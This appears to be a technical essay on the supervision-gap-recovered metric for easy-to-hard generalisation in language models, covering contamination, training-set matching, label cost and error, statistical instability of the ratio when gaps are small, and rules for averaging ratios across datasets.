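Qwen-72B's results on StrategyQA fit this second pattern, since its training data apparently included those questions with written reasoning. Given four examples with reasoning, the model scored about 85% on the hard questions, with a difference of 0.2 points between easy and hard examples. Without examples, it scored no more than 67.1%. Llama-2-70b and Mixtral-8x7B also scored no more than 67.1%, with or without examples. Qwen's supervision gap was at least 17.8 points, and its SGR was within about 0.01 of 1.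 If the training data did include the questions, contamination widened the gap, and the near-perfect SGR mostly reflects recall.

Researchers disagree about how much contamination explains the gains from random rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results in reinforcement learning to contamination. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) describes a change inside the model from reasoning to recall, but it counts any question the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, which would include questions the model had learned to solve. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) studies random rewards with training questions believed to be new to Qwen2.5-Math, and finds that the limit on updates mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are. Even if the training questions were new, the model may have seen the test questions.

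Newer test questions give a more direct check. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition. On the 2025 edition, written after the models' knowledge cutoff, the rewards that didn't use correct answers changed its score by −0.4 to 4.5 points. Each edition has only 30 questions, so 10 points is about three questions. The newer questions may also differ from the older ones in other ways. Hase and colleagues recommend that easy-to-hard studies use test questions that are private or newer than the model's training data.

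## The hard-trained ceiling and matched training-set sizes

The hard-trained ceiling stands for what a developer could achieve with correct labels for hard questions. Hase and colleagues call it an "oracle upper bound", but they used only eight or ten examples in a prompt, or 160 to train a linear probe or fine-tune with QLoRA. Better training or a larger set of hard questions could raise their ceilings.

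A ceiling that is too low inflates supervision gap recovered (SGR). In the table, the invented model's floor stays at 48% and its easy-trained score at 55%.

| Hard-trained ceiling | Supervision gap | SGR |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 14 points | 0.50 |
| 58% | 10 points | 0.70 |
| 56% | 8 points | 0.88 |
| 55% | 7 points | 1.00 |
| 53% | 5 points | 1.40 |

The rate at which SGR changes as the ceiling rises is

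dSGR/dH = −(E − U) / (H − U)².

With the ceiling at 58%, raising it by one point lowers SGR by about 0.07, while raising the floor by one point lowers SGR by about 0.03. The ceiling has the larger effect whenever SGR is between 0.5 and 1. At an SGR of 0.96, which Hase and colleagues report for ARC sorted by school grade, a small error in the ceiling changes SGR 24 times as much as an equal error in the floor.

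Poor training doesn't distort the ratio if it shrinks both gains by the same proportion. For example, if it halves them, the invented model scores 51.5% after easy training and 53% after hard training, and SGR is still 0.70. The ratio rises when the training suits easy data better than hard data.

### How a ceiling ends up too low

Too little training is one possible cause. With 160 examples, QLoRA made only about 12 updates to the model's added parameters, using settings that Hase and colleagues had chosen in early experiments with a smaller model on ARC. With training questions of mixed difficulty, QLoRA raised Llama-2-70b's score on MMLU-STEM-5 by 4.5 points over the floor, the probe raised it by 4.7, and ten examples in the prompt raised it by 8.5. If hard examples follow the same pattern, the QLoRA and probe ceilings on this dataset are well below what the model could reach. On StrategyQA,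 QLoRA did better than prompting, so the method that gives the highest ceiling depends on the dataset.

Smaller models may need more hard data to reach a fair ceiling. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, fine-tuned models of several sizes on MMLU questions. Fine-tuning on between 256 and 1,024 good labels elicited most of Llama-3-70B's knowledge, but didn't reliably do so for Llama-3-8B.

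Training settings that work for easy data may also be wrong for hard data. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) reports that hard examples produced larger gradients than easy ones throughout fine-tuning of a model that handles images and text. Gradients determine how training changes the model's weights, so a learning rate that suits easy examples could be too high for hard ones. Hase and colleagues' QLoRA runs used the AdamW training algorithm, which reduces this problem by rescaling gradients.

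Tuning the settings separately for each training set is a better safeguard. Researchers can tune the hard-trained model on hard questions held out of both training and testing. They should tune the easy-trained model on easy questions only, as with the zero-shot prompt.

Wrong labels also lower the ceiling, because the model learns from the mistakes. If errors in the hard labels lower the invented model's ceiling by three points, to 55%, SGR rises from 0.70 to 1 even though the easy-trained model is no better than before. It only matches a model trained on faulty hard labels, whereas the ceiling is supposed to represent training on correct ones.

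Even well-labelled hard questions may not be the best training data. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) tested a method in which a student model learns from a teacher's feedback on the student's own answers. Students trained only on very hard mathematics or only on grade-school problems generally did worse than those trained on a varied mixture. The three sets came from different sources, so difficulty may not explain all of the difference. But a model trained on mixed data could plausibly score higher than a hard-trained "ceiling".

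Training with worse labels can also match or exceed a reference score. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) compares reward models, which learn to predict which replies people prefer. When the test data resembled the training data, one method that used a weaker model's labels scored an average of 0.11 points higher than the reference trained on correct labels. The difference is practically a tie, but it would push a recovered-gap ratio slightly above 1.

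### Why the training sets must be the same size

If the easy-trained model gets more examples than the hard-trained one, SGR mixes the effect of difficulty with the effect of quantity. Suppose training on 160 easy questions brings the invented model to 55%, and training on 320 brings it to 58.5%. If the ceiling comes from training on 160 hard questions, SGR is 0.70 with the equal-sized easy set and 10.5/10, or 1.05, with the larger one. The difference of 0.35 comes from having twice as much data.

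Matching the sizes is difficult when hard questions are scarce. On MMLU-STEM-5, training on 160 of the 603 college questions leaves 443 for testing. Training on 320 would leave 283, and the margin of error on an accuracy of 55% would grow from 4.6 to 5.8 points. The 1,143 high-school questions would allow a much larger easy training set, but then the training sizes would no longer match.

Hase and colleagues attribute the limit of 160 training questions to MMLU, but StrategyQA is more restrictive. It has only 427 hard questions, so training on 160 leaves 267 for testing. Repeating each experiment with five random selections helps, because nearly every hard question then appears in the test set at least once. In-context learning largely avoids the problem because it uses at most ten questions.

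Matching makes the two models' training sets the same size, but SGR still depends on what that size is. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that the best difficulty for training data rises as the amount of data grows. They explain this with two kinds of loss. A model trained on easy problems has to extend what it learned to harder ones, while a model trained on a few hard problems may not learn them well enough to solve new ones like them. More data reduces both losses, but easy data stops helping sooner.

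Liu and colleagues tested the explanation with computer-generated arithmetic problems, setting difficulty by the number of operations. They fine-tuned a model on problems with 6, 10 or 14 operations and tested it on problems with 2 to 20. When the training problems were very hard and too few, the model got worse at every level of difficulty, including the hardest. Training had already converged, so more passes over the same problems probably wouldn't have helped. The hard-trained "ceiling" can therefore be below the floor even when the training sets are the same size. With more data, training on hard problems began to improve scores on hard tests, while training on easy problems brought only limited gains.

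SGR may therefore fall as both training sets grow. If ten times as much data raised the invented model's easy-trained score to 56% and its ceiling to 64%, SGR would drop from 0.70 to 8/16, or 0.50, even though both scores had risen. Papers that report SGR should also report the training-set size.

Dataset size only partly explains which difficulty of training data works best. Liu and colleagues also split three real datasets into equal thirds by difficulty and tested on general benchmarks. The easiest third worked best in both datasets with 200,000 examples, while the middle third worked best in the dataset with 94,000. If size alone determined the result, the best third should have been harder in the larger datasets than in the smaller one.

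### Examples, tokens, cost or training steps

Two training sets can be equal by one count and unequal by another.

| Unit | What is equal | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Number of labelled questions | Length of the solutions and price of the labels |
| Tokens | Amount of training text | Number of different questions |
| Labelling cost | Money or experts' time | Number of examples |
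| Training steps | Number of updates to the model | Number of different questions and how much each update teaches |

Hase and colleagues match the number of examples, but sets of equal size can still differ greatly in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. If GSM8K's solutions averaged 2.5 steps for easy problems and 8 for hard ones, with 25 tokens per step, 160 easy solutions would contain 10,000 tokens and 160 hard ones 32,000. Matching the hard set's token count would then take 512 easy problems.

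The extra text may help the hard-trained model regardless of difficulty, because it contains more worked steps to learn from. *Complexity-Based Prompting for Multi-Step Reasoning* (2022) checks for this in prompts by comparing eight examples of nine steps each with a larger number of simpler examples that also total 72 steps. The problem is harder to avoid in Liu and colleagues' experiments on real datasets, which measure difficulty by solution length, so their hard sets always contain more text than easier sets with the same number of examples.

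SGR compares an easy label with a hard one, so the natural default is to match training sets by number of examples. When the labels include worked solutions, researchers should also report the number of tokens and repeat the easy training with matched tokens. If 512 easy problems matched the hard set's tokens and brought the invented model to 56%, its SGR would be 0.80 instead of 0.70, and the difference would be the effect of counting tokens rather than examples. The choice of unit matters less for multiple-choice questions without written reasoning, because every label is short.

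### When hard labels cost more or contain more mistakes

In one experiment, Hase and colleagues deliberately compared training sets of different sizes to see whether easy or hard data gives better results for the same labelling cost. They assumed that a hard label costs twice as much as an easy one, trained linear probes on 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 or 320 questions, and compared sets of equal cost, such as 40 easy questions and 20 hard ones. More often than not, the easy set gave higher accuracy on hard test questions.

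The price ratio is an assumption. Hase and colleagues note that MMLU-STEM-5 has about twice as many high-school questions as college ones, but we can't infer what questions cost from how many there are. Hase (2024), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of easy training data*, writes that some kinds of hard data can easily cost twice as much and contain twice as many errors. With specialised experts, the cost difference could be much larger.

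In a separate experiment, Hase and colleagues trained probes on equal numbers of easy or hard examples from MMLU-STEM-5 and varied the share of wrong labels. They assumed that hard labels are wrong twice as often as easy ones. Probes trained on easy data did better on the hard test than those trained on hard data once about 10% of easy labels and 20% of hard labels were wrong.

How often hard labels are wrong depends on the subject. Hase and colleagues cite an estimated expert accuracy of 89.8% on MMLU, which means about 10% of labels would be wrong. That is half the error rate at which training on easy data gave better results. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, they put expert accuracy at no more than 72%, so at least 28% of experts' labels would be wrong. The case for easy data is therefore stronger for questions like GPQA's than for the college questions in the experiment.

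Both experiments address whether to buy easy or hard labels. If a hard label costs c times as much as an easy one, the buyer compares the score from c × n easy examples with the score from n hard ones. SGR compares the scores from n easy and n hard examples, and assumes that both sets of labels are correct. A change in experts' wages could reverse the buyer's decision without changing how well the model generalises from easy to hard questions.

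The best data to buy also depends on the budget. Mallen and Belrose priced a good label at $1 and a weak one, produced by a small model, at $0.10. For budgets up to $64, buying only weak labels worked best. A mixture was best between $256 and $512, and buying only good labels was best from $1,024. They varied the quality of the labels rather than the difficulty of the questions, but the pattern could be similar for a developer choosing between easy and hard data.

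### Data budgets in two other studies

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* and *Hard Examples Are All You Need* seem to disagree about which data is better. They set their data budgets differently, and neither makes the comparison that SGR requires.

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* uses competition mathematics problems at five levels and counts levels 1 to 3 as easy. Its main fine-tuning comparison uses models trained on all levels as the ceiling for models trained on easy problems. The training sets aren't matched in size, as the full collection has 11,500 problems, more than twice as many as its easy part. The models went through their training data three times, so the ceiling models also got more updates. An appendix adds a model trained only on hard problems, but the researchers don't report matching its training set to the easy one.

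The table gives accuracy on the hard test problems for a 7-billion-parameter model. The columns are for two different sources of worked solutions.

| Training problems | PRM800K solutions | MetaMath solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 12.2% | 14.9% |
| Hard | 13.0% | 15.3% |
| All levels | 9.9% | 13.7% |

SGR is above 1 for any floor below the ceiling if the all-levels model is the ceiling, but below 1 if the hard-trained model is. The differences are small, since the PRM800K scores correspond to 32, 34 and 26 correct answers on the test's 262 hard problems. The all-levels model did best across all 500 test problems.

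For reinforcement learning, the researchers set the same maximum of 500 training steps for easy and hard training. They started from the easy-trained model that scored 12.2% on hard problems. Further training on easy problems raised this to 14.1%, while training on hard problems lowered it to 9.2%. If 12.2% is the floor, SGR is 1.9/(−3.0), or −0.63, which is negative even though easy training improved the score. The researchers did not report SGR or PGR because easy-trained models sometimes beat models trained on all levels.

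Even the easy-trained models had some help from hard labels, because the researchers kept the version of each model that scored best on a validation set that included problems from all five levels.

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (*Hard Examples Are All You Need*, 2025) matched their training data more carefully. They had each model attempt every training question several times, then trained it on either the 10% it got right most often or the 10% it got right least often. For GSM8K, each set had about 747 problems. They also kept the number of attempts per problem and the number of updates the same for both sets.

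The models had unequal opportunities to learn even though they received the same number of updates. They were trained with GRPO, in which a model learns only from differences between its attempts at the same problem, so it learns nothing from an update if all the attempts are right or all are wrong. In the table of GSM8K results, a "useful" update is one with both right and wrong attempts.

| Model | Gain from easiest 10% | Gain from hardest 10% | Useful updates, easiest | Useful updates, hardest |
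|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 points | 34.2 points | 3.7% | 34.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 points | 39.4 points | 7.8% | 29.5% |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 points | 37.3 points | 6.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 points | 40.3 points | 20.9% | 55.2% |

When Qwen3-4B trained on easy problems, about 37 of 1,000 updates were useful, compared with 341 when it trained on hard problems. Easy data worked nearly as well as hard data for Llama-3.1-8B, which was weaker at the start and still made mistakes on the "easy" problems. Easy data gave poor results for the other models partly because, with this training method, a model learns almost nothing from problems it already solves.

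Another of their experiments separates the effect of training-set size from that of difficulty. They divided 1,000 GSM8K problems into those the model usually got wrong and those it got right at least a quarter of the time. For Phi-4, the harder group had 343 problems and the easier group had 657. Training on the harder group brought its accuracy to 92%, compared with 80% for the whole easier group and 78% for 343 of the easier problems. Reducing the easier set to the same size therefore lowered accuracy by two points, while using harder problems at that size raised it by 14.

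These ratios of gains aren't SGR, because Pikus and colleagues tested on all of GSM8K's test questions, not only the hard ones. Their one harder test was 15 problems from the 2025 AIME competition. Qwen3-4B solved five of them within eight attempts, both before training and after easy training, and six after hard training. SGR on this test would be 0, but the supervision gap is only one problem.

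Pikus and colleagues recommend hard examples to developers who can't afford many labels. But their method finds the hardest 10% by checking the model's attempts against correct answers for the entire pool. The training sets are equal in size, but choosing either one takes ten times as many labels as training on it.

Matching the number of examples isn't enough to produce a ceiling either. Kordi and colleagues divided each dataset into ten equal groups by difficulty and trained for five passes on one group at a time. They trained on every question in the group, so none were left for a test at the same difficulty.

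### Questions without an answer key

Measuring the ceiling requires correct answers to hard questions, both to train the model and to score it. Measuring the floor and the easy-trained score also requires them for scoring. Researchers therefore can't calculate SGR for questions that nobody can check.

Errors in the answer key can also distort SGR. If 10% of the test answers are wrong and no model ever gives those wrong answers, all three scores shrink by the same factor and SGR stays the same. But the people who labelled the test may have made the same mistakes in the training data. Suppose the hard-trained model learns these mistakes and repeats them on half of the affected test questions, while the other two versions never do. The invented scores become 43.2% for the floor, 49.5% after easy training and 57.2% for the ceiling. SGR falls from 0.70 to 0.45 because the hard-trained model gets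 credit for repeating the mistakes.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, discuss the missing answer key for AI agents that do safety research. Developers might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, which people can check, and hope that it becomes good at designing new experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. People are much worse at judging those experiments. They point out that nobody can measure this generalisation directly without a way to evaluate the new experiments.

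For research on the problem, Bowkis and colleagues suggest stand-in tasks with known answers, such as tasks that experts can judge but other people can't, or research projects completed after the model's training data ends. Researchers can use such tasks to calculate a ceiling, but only for work that someone already knows how to check. For other work, Bowkis and colleagues say researchers could either learn enough about generalisation to predict it without a test or find better ways to check the answers, for example by breaking a task into parts that people can judge.

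## Why the ratio becomes unstable when the gap is small

Random errors in the three scores affect supervision gap recovered (SGR) more when the floor and ceiling are close together. The invented model's scores of 48%, 55% and 58% would each be slightly different on another set of test questions. Calculating SGR involves dividing these errors by the supervision gap, so an error of 2 points in the easy-trained score changes SGR by 0.10 if the gap is 20 points and by 0.50 if it is 4 points.

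### The size of the error

An approximate standard error for SGR follows from how much SGR changes when each score rises by one point. In terms of the gap, D:

- a higher easy-trained score raises SGR by 1/D;
- a higher ceiling lowers it by SGR/D;
- a higher floor lowers it by (1 − SGR)/D.

If the errors in the three scores are independent, the variance of SGR (the square of its standard error) is the sum of the scores' variances, each multiplied by the square of its effect:

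Var(SGR) ≈ [Var(E) + SGR² Var(H) + (1 − SGR)² Var(U)] / D².

Statisticians call this approximation the delta method. Suppose each score has a standard error of 2 points, which is typical for a test of about 600 questions. With an SGR of 0.70, the part in square brackets is 4 × (1 + 0.49 + 0.09) = 6.32, and its square root is about 2.5 points. Dividing this square root by the gap gives the standard error of SGR, and multiplying that by 1.96 gives the 95% margin of error.

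| Supervision gap | 95% margin with 600 questions | Approximate interval | Questions needed for a margin of ±0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | ±0.25 | 0.45 to 0.95 | 3,600 |
| 10 points | ±0.49 | 0.21 to 1.19 | 14,600 |
| 4 points | ±1.23 | −0.53 to 1.93 | 91,000 |

For the hypothetical model with a 10-point gap, the data are consistent both with easy training recovering a fifth of the gap and with it working better than hard training. Halving the gap doubles the ratio's margin of error, and bringing the margin back down takes four times as many questions.

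For any SGR between 0 and 1, the part in brackets is between 1.5 and 2 times the variance of a single score, so the margin of error depends mostly on the gap and the size of the test. In the example, the easy-trained score contributes 63% of the variance, the ceiling 31% and the floor 6%. A badly chosen prompt can still bias the floor by far more than its random error.

Researchers usually test all three versions of a model on the same questions, so the errors partly cancel and the margin is often narrower than in the table. Even so, Hase and colleagues, who estimated their margins by resampling, report an SGR of 0.72 ± 0.93 on the hard StrategyQA questions.

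### Where the approximation fails

The formula assumes that equal errors in opposite directions change SGR by equal amounts, which is roughly true only when the errors are small compared with the gap. If the invented model's ceiling were measured 4 points too high, at 62%, SGR would fall from 0.70 to 0.50, but if it were measured 4 points too low, at 54%, SGR would rise to 1.17. The formula predicts a change of 0.28 in both cases. With a true gap of 10 points, it puts 95% of results between 0.21 and 1.19, while the real range is about 0.19 to 1.39.

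Whether the formula is safe to use depends on how many standard errors the gap is from zero. If the floor and ceiling each have a standard error of 2 points, the standard error of the gap is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 points. The three gaps in the table are then 7.1, 3.5 and 1.4 standard errors from zero.

Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, recommends the delta method only when the denominator is more than three standard errors from zero. Marsaglia (2006), in *Ratios of Normal Variables*, requires more than four for the ratio itself to be close to normally distributed. The 20-point gap meets both thresholds, the invented model's 10-point gap meets only Franz's, and the 4-point gap meets neither.

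Even with many observations, the denominator can be too few standard errors from zero for the ratio to be stable. In *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations*, Derumigny, Girard and Guyonvarch (2019) simulated a ratio whose denominator had a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 1. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true ratio close to 95% of the time only with more than 300,000 observations. With 300,000 observations, the denominator's mean was about 5.5 standard errors from zero.

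With a true gap of 4 points, the measured ceiling would be at or below the measured floor in about 8% of repeated experiments. In about 1% of all experiments, the two would be equal and SGR would be undefined. Only slightly more than half of the experiments would give an SGR between 0 and 1, even though the true value is 0.70.

### Heavy tails and the missing mean

A ratio whose denominator can come close to zero has heavy tails, so extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution, and the ratio may not have a mean. For example, the ratio of two independent normal variables has heavy tails and neither a mean nor a variance (Díaz-Francés and Rubio, 2013, *On the existence of a normal approximation to the distribution*).

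The mean fails to exist because smaller denominators become rarer only as fast as the ratios they produce become larger. A measured gap within 0.1 points of zero is about a tenth as likely as one within 1 point, but it gives ratios about ten times as large. Each tenfold step towards zero therefore adds about as much to the average size of the ratio as the step before it, and the total never settles. If the probability density of the gap near zero is about c, and the gain from easy training is about g, gaps between a and b contribute

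∫ (c g / x) dx = c g ln(b/a),

where the integral runs from a to b. This grows without limit as a approaches zero.

Averaging many such ratios may not help. Franz gives the extreme case of two independent normal variables, each with mean zero. Their ratio follows the Cauchy distribution, and the average of any number of values from it is as widely spread as a single value.

Test scores aren't exactly normally distributed, and the smallest possible nonzero gap is one question. The average SGR is therefore finite if researchers leave out the undefined cases, where the gap is zero, but a few tiny gaps can still dominate it.

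This instability matters little when the denominator is far from zero. In education research, Hake's ratio divides a class's gain between two tests by the largest gain it could have made. *Novel computational approaches for ratio distributions with an application to Hake's ratio* (2024) finds that observed values typically follow a nearly normal distribution, although in theory the ratio has no mean. The denominator is the difference between a perfect score and the class's first score, so it is small only for classes that did very well on the first test.

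### Values from 5.38 to −23.80

Recovered-gap ratios can reach absurd values in real experiments. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, studied whether a linear probe could find the right answer in a model's hidden states when the model gave a wrong one. They fine-tuned eight base models on each of 12 datasets to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contained Bob. In Bob's addition problems, for example, a sum counts as correct if its first digit is one too high. In his geography questions, the largest city in a region counts as its capital.

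Mallen and colleagues counted the easiest quarter of each dataset as easy and the hardest quarter as hard, by measures such as a city's population or the size of the numbers. In the main test, they trained probes on Alice's easy questions and applied them to Bob's hard ones, so the probes had to generalise to harder questions and an untruthful model at the same time.

Mallen and colleagues scored the probes by performance gap recovered (PGR), calculated from AUROC. The ceiling was a probe trained on correct labels and tested on Alice's hard questions. The floor was a probe trained on Bob's wrong labels and scored against the true answers to his hard questions. PGR uses the same division as SGR, but its floor is an untruthful predictor instead of an untrained model. Such a floor can be well below chance, which widens the gap.

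The table shows six of the datasets and three of the probes. The "paired" probe, which did best overall, is logistic regression on hidden states from two versions of each question, one followed by the true answer and one by the false answer. "Difference in means" compares the average hidden states for true and false examples. CCS (contrast-consistent search) learns mostly without labels, by searching for a pattern in which the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one.

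| Dataset | Floor | Ceiling | Gap | Paired | Difference in means | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.26 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Subtraction | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Review sentiment | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Modular addition | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Capitals | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.04 | −1.03 | −1.84 | −6.68 |
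| Authors | 0.64 | 0.64 | below 0.01 | −2.76 | 5.38 | −14.59 |

On the authors dataset, which asks who wrote a book, PGR ranged from 5.38 for difference in means to −23.80 for a version of CCS trained on questions of all difficulties. The floor and ceiling both round to 0.64, so the gap was less than 0.01. If the gap was 0.006, a PGR of 5.38 means an AUROC only about 0.03 above the floor, and a PGR of −23.80 means an AUROC about 0.14 below it, which is close to chance. The order of the probes may be meaningful, but the size of the ratios is almost useless for judging how well the probes worked.

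The results for capitals are easier to interpret. Every probe had a negative PGR, from −0.93 to −8.43, so all of them did worse than the floor, but the small gap exaggerates how much worse. The paired probe's PGR of −1.03 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.85, which is still good and is 0.04 below the floor. The same shortfall on the squaring dataset would have given a PGR of only −0.07.

Mallen and colleagues explain that the models had difficulty learning Bob's mistakes on these two datasets, so the floor and ceiling were close together. A small gap may therefore mean only that an experiment failed to create the difference it was meant to measure.

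### Averaging the scores before dividing

Mallen and colleagues average the AUROCs across datasets and then divide once, to avoid these extreme values in their overall results. Across 11 datasets, the paired probe has an average AUROC of 0.79, the floor 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. (They left out the twelfth dataset because all its easy questions had the same answer.) These rounded figures give a PGR of 0.26/0.34, or 0.76, compared with the published 0.75. The plain mean of the probe's 11 separate ratios is only 0.27, because the capitals and authors datasets pull it down.

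Dividing once gives more weight to datasets with larger gaps. If Rᵢ is the ratio on dataset i and Dᵢ is its gap, the gain on that dataset is Rᵢ × Dᵢ. The ratio of the average gain to the average gap is therefore

Σ RᵢDᵢ / Σ Dᵢ,

which is a weighted average of the separate ratios. Suppose the invented model has an SGR of 0.70 on its original test, where the gap is 10 points, and 0.90 on another test, where the gap is 40. Dividing once gives (7 + 36)/50 = 0.86, while the plain mean is 0.80.

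In the study by Mallen and colleagues, the squaring dataset has 14 times the weight of capitals, and the authors dataset has almost none. This weighting keeps noisy ratios from dominating the result, but it also gives datasets influence for a reason unrelated to their importance. Squaring and subtraction count heavily because Bob's mistakes there put the floor far below chance. The overall score of 0.75 also doesn't show that every probe fell below the floor on capitals.

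Dividing once gives the total gain from easy training as a share of the total gain from hard training. The plain mean of the ratios gives the average share per dataset, with each dataset counting equally. That average can be useful, but it requires every dataset to have a gap large enough to measure its ratio well.

Researchers who measure scientific impact have argued over the same choice when comparing a paper's citations with the number expected for its field. *Towards a new crown indicator* (2010) shows that dividing total citations by total expected citations gives more weight to papers with higher expected counts. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) gives an example in which the same set of publications scores 1.07, above expectation, when the ratios are averaged, and 0.88, below expectation, when the totals are divided. The review reports that researchers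 now seem to prefer averaging the ratios. Their reasons don't transfer easily to SGR, because a supervision gap can be negative and an expected citation count can't.

When the gaps are wide and similar, it makes little difference whether we average the ratios or divide the average gain by the average gap. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) trains a strong model on labels from several weak ones and averages the PGRs calculated for each weak model. The ceiling is 89.8% and the five weak models score between 68.5% and 73.1%, so every gap is at least 16 points. For a student with 83.2% accuracy, both methods give 0.64.

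### Medians, minimum gaps and clipping

Other ways of handling small gaps have their own biases. The next table shows the results of applying several of them to the 11 ratios that Mallen and colleagues report for each probe. Only the first row is their own summary.

| Rule | Paired | Difference in means | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the scores, then divide once | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Plain mean of the ratios | 0.27 | 0.88 | −1.46 |
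| Median ratio | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Mean of the middle ratios | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Mean without capitals and authors | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Mean after clipping to 0–1 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.48 |

The plain mean ranks difference in means first, entirely because of its 5.38 on authors. Without that dataset, its mean would be 0.43.

Burns and colleagues summarise PGR on language tasks by its median, which one extreme value can barely affect. Research on game-playing programs has used medians for the same reason. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) describes a learning method that looked far better than its rivals on average only because of its score in one game, Zaxxon. But a median doesn't reflect how bad the worst results are. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) warns that developers can get a high median and a poor mean by tuning a program for the games near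 the median.

A compromise is the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it for game scores scaled so that random play is 0 and human play is 1, a ratio of the same form as SGR. Applied to the table, the interquartile mean drops the two highest and two lowest of each probe's 11 ratios. For the paired probe, this removes the failures on capitals and authors as well as the two best results.

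Trimming doesn't necessarily remove bias. In Franz's simulations of averaged ratios, the average was too high in some conditions and too low in others. Trimming the extremes made it less variable but left the bias. Larger samples could make the confidence intervals less reliable by narrowing them around the wrong value.

Researchers can set a minimum gap, for instance three standard errors, and report the ratio only when the measured gap exceeds it. This works well when the true gap is large, but when it is small, only experiments that overestimate it pass. Suppose the true gap is 4 points, the true SGR is 0.70 and each score again has an independent standard error of 2 points. Three standard errors of the gap is then about 8.5 points. About 6% of experiments would pass, and their average SGR would be about 0.58.

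Confidence intervals have a similar problem. Franz points out that if researchers report a ratio only when its interval is finite, the reported intervals can contain the true value much less than 95% of the time.

Leaving out datasets with small gaps also changes what the average measures. A small gap can mean that the model already did well without training, or that hard labels helped little. The average then covers only tasks where hard labels made a clear difference. Researchers should choose the minimum gap before they see the ratios and list the scores for the datasets they leave out. Otherwise, they could remove a result like the one for capitals because it is unwelcome.

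Some researchers clip the ratio, setting values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. *Random Latent Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports game scores with and without this clipping. For SGR, clipping hides cases where easy training did harm or worked better than hard training.

Clipping also biases values near 1 downwards. If easy and hard training are equally good and the gap is 10 points, about half of the measured ratios will be above 1. Clipping reduces these to 1 but leaves the lower ones unchanged, so the average is about 0.89. Many of Hase and colleagues' estimates are close to 1, where this bias is largest.

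In the table, clipping puts difference in means ahead of the paired probe. On the authors dataset, clipping changes the score for difference in means from 5.38 to a perfect 1 and the score for the paired probe from −2.76 to 0, so the dataset with almost no gap gives difference in means the largest advantage that clipping allows.

Dividing once is the best of these rules for a single overall figure, provided the total gap is large compared with its error. It doesn't make the ratios for individual datasets more reliable, and it doesn't help a study whose only dataset has a small gap.

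### Better models leave less to measure

As models improve, the floor rises towards 100% and leaves less room for a gap. Llama-2-70b's zero-shot score on ARC was 85.9%, so a perfect ceiling would have been only 14.1 points higher. The model had far more room to improve on GSM8K, but leading models had reached about 95% on that benchmark by early 2025. If a model gets that score without examples, training can add at most about 5 points.

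Suppose such a model scores 95% on the 333 hard GSM8K problems that Hase and colleagues used, getting about 17 wrong. If training on hard problems raises its score to 97%, the supervision gap is fewer than seven problems, so one more correct answer from the easy-trained model raises SGR by 0.15. For an SGR of 0.70, the error formula gives a margin of about ±1.2. Even that margin is unreliable, because the gap is only 1.3 standard errors from zero. Some of the remaining mistakes may also come from faulty questions, which better training can't fix.

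Scores near 100% do have smaller standard errors, but the gap shrinks faster. Let q be the share of the n test questions that the untrained model gets wrong, and suppose hard training always removes the same fraction of these mistakes. The gap is then proportional to q, while for small q its standard error is roughly proportional to √(q/n). The gap divided by its standard error is proportional to

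q / √(q/n) = √(nq).

The precision of SGR therefore depends on nq, the number of questions the untrained model gets wrong. A model that makes mistakes a quarter as often needs a test four times as long for the same precision. Adding questions that the untrained model already answers correctly hardly improves precision.

A high zero-shot score can also make SGR less relevant. If the model already answers the hard questions correctly, developers don't need labels for them, so it matters little whether easy labels would have worked as well. An SGR near 0 or far above 1 on such a test doesn't show whether easy training would help on questions the model still gets wrong.

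Harder tests leave more room for a gap, but they tend to have few questions with trustworthy answers. CritPt, the physics benchmark, has only 70 problems. At an accuracy near 50%, each score would have a standard error of about 6 points, so a margin of ±0.25 around an SGR of 0.70 would require a supervision gap of about 59 points. With the 668 questions from Humanity's Last Exam that reviewers could confirm in their released form, the same margin would require a gap of about 19 points. That assumes every question is available for testing, although the hard-trained model would need some of them for training.

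## Confidence intervals and tests for the ratio

Researchers who repeat an easy-to-hard experiment could get a different supervision gap recovered (SGR) for three reasons. They might draw different test questions, which is the only source of error that the standard-error formula covers. They might draw different training examples, and one set of ten high-school questions may happen to suit a college test better than another. Training can also involve chance, because two fine-tuning runs on the same 160 questions can produce different models if the questions come in a different order or the added parameters start from different values.

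In-context learning doesn't change the model's weights, so only the first two reasons apply to it. The zero-shot floor uses no examples and varies only with the test questions. When Hase and colleagues had models write out their reasoning, they always took the most probable next token, so generating the answers added no random variation.

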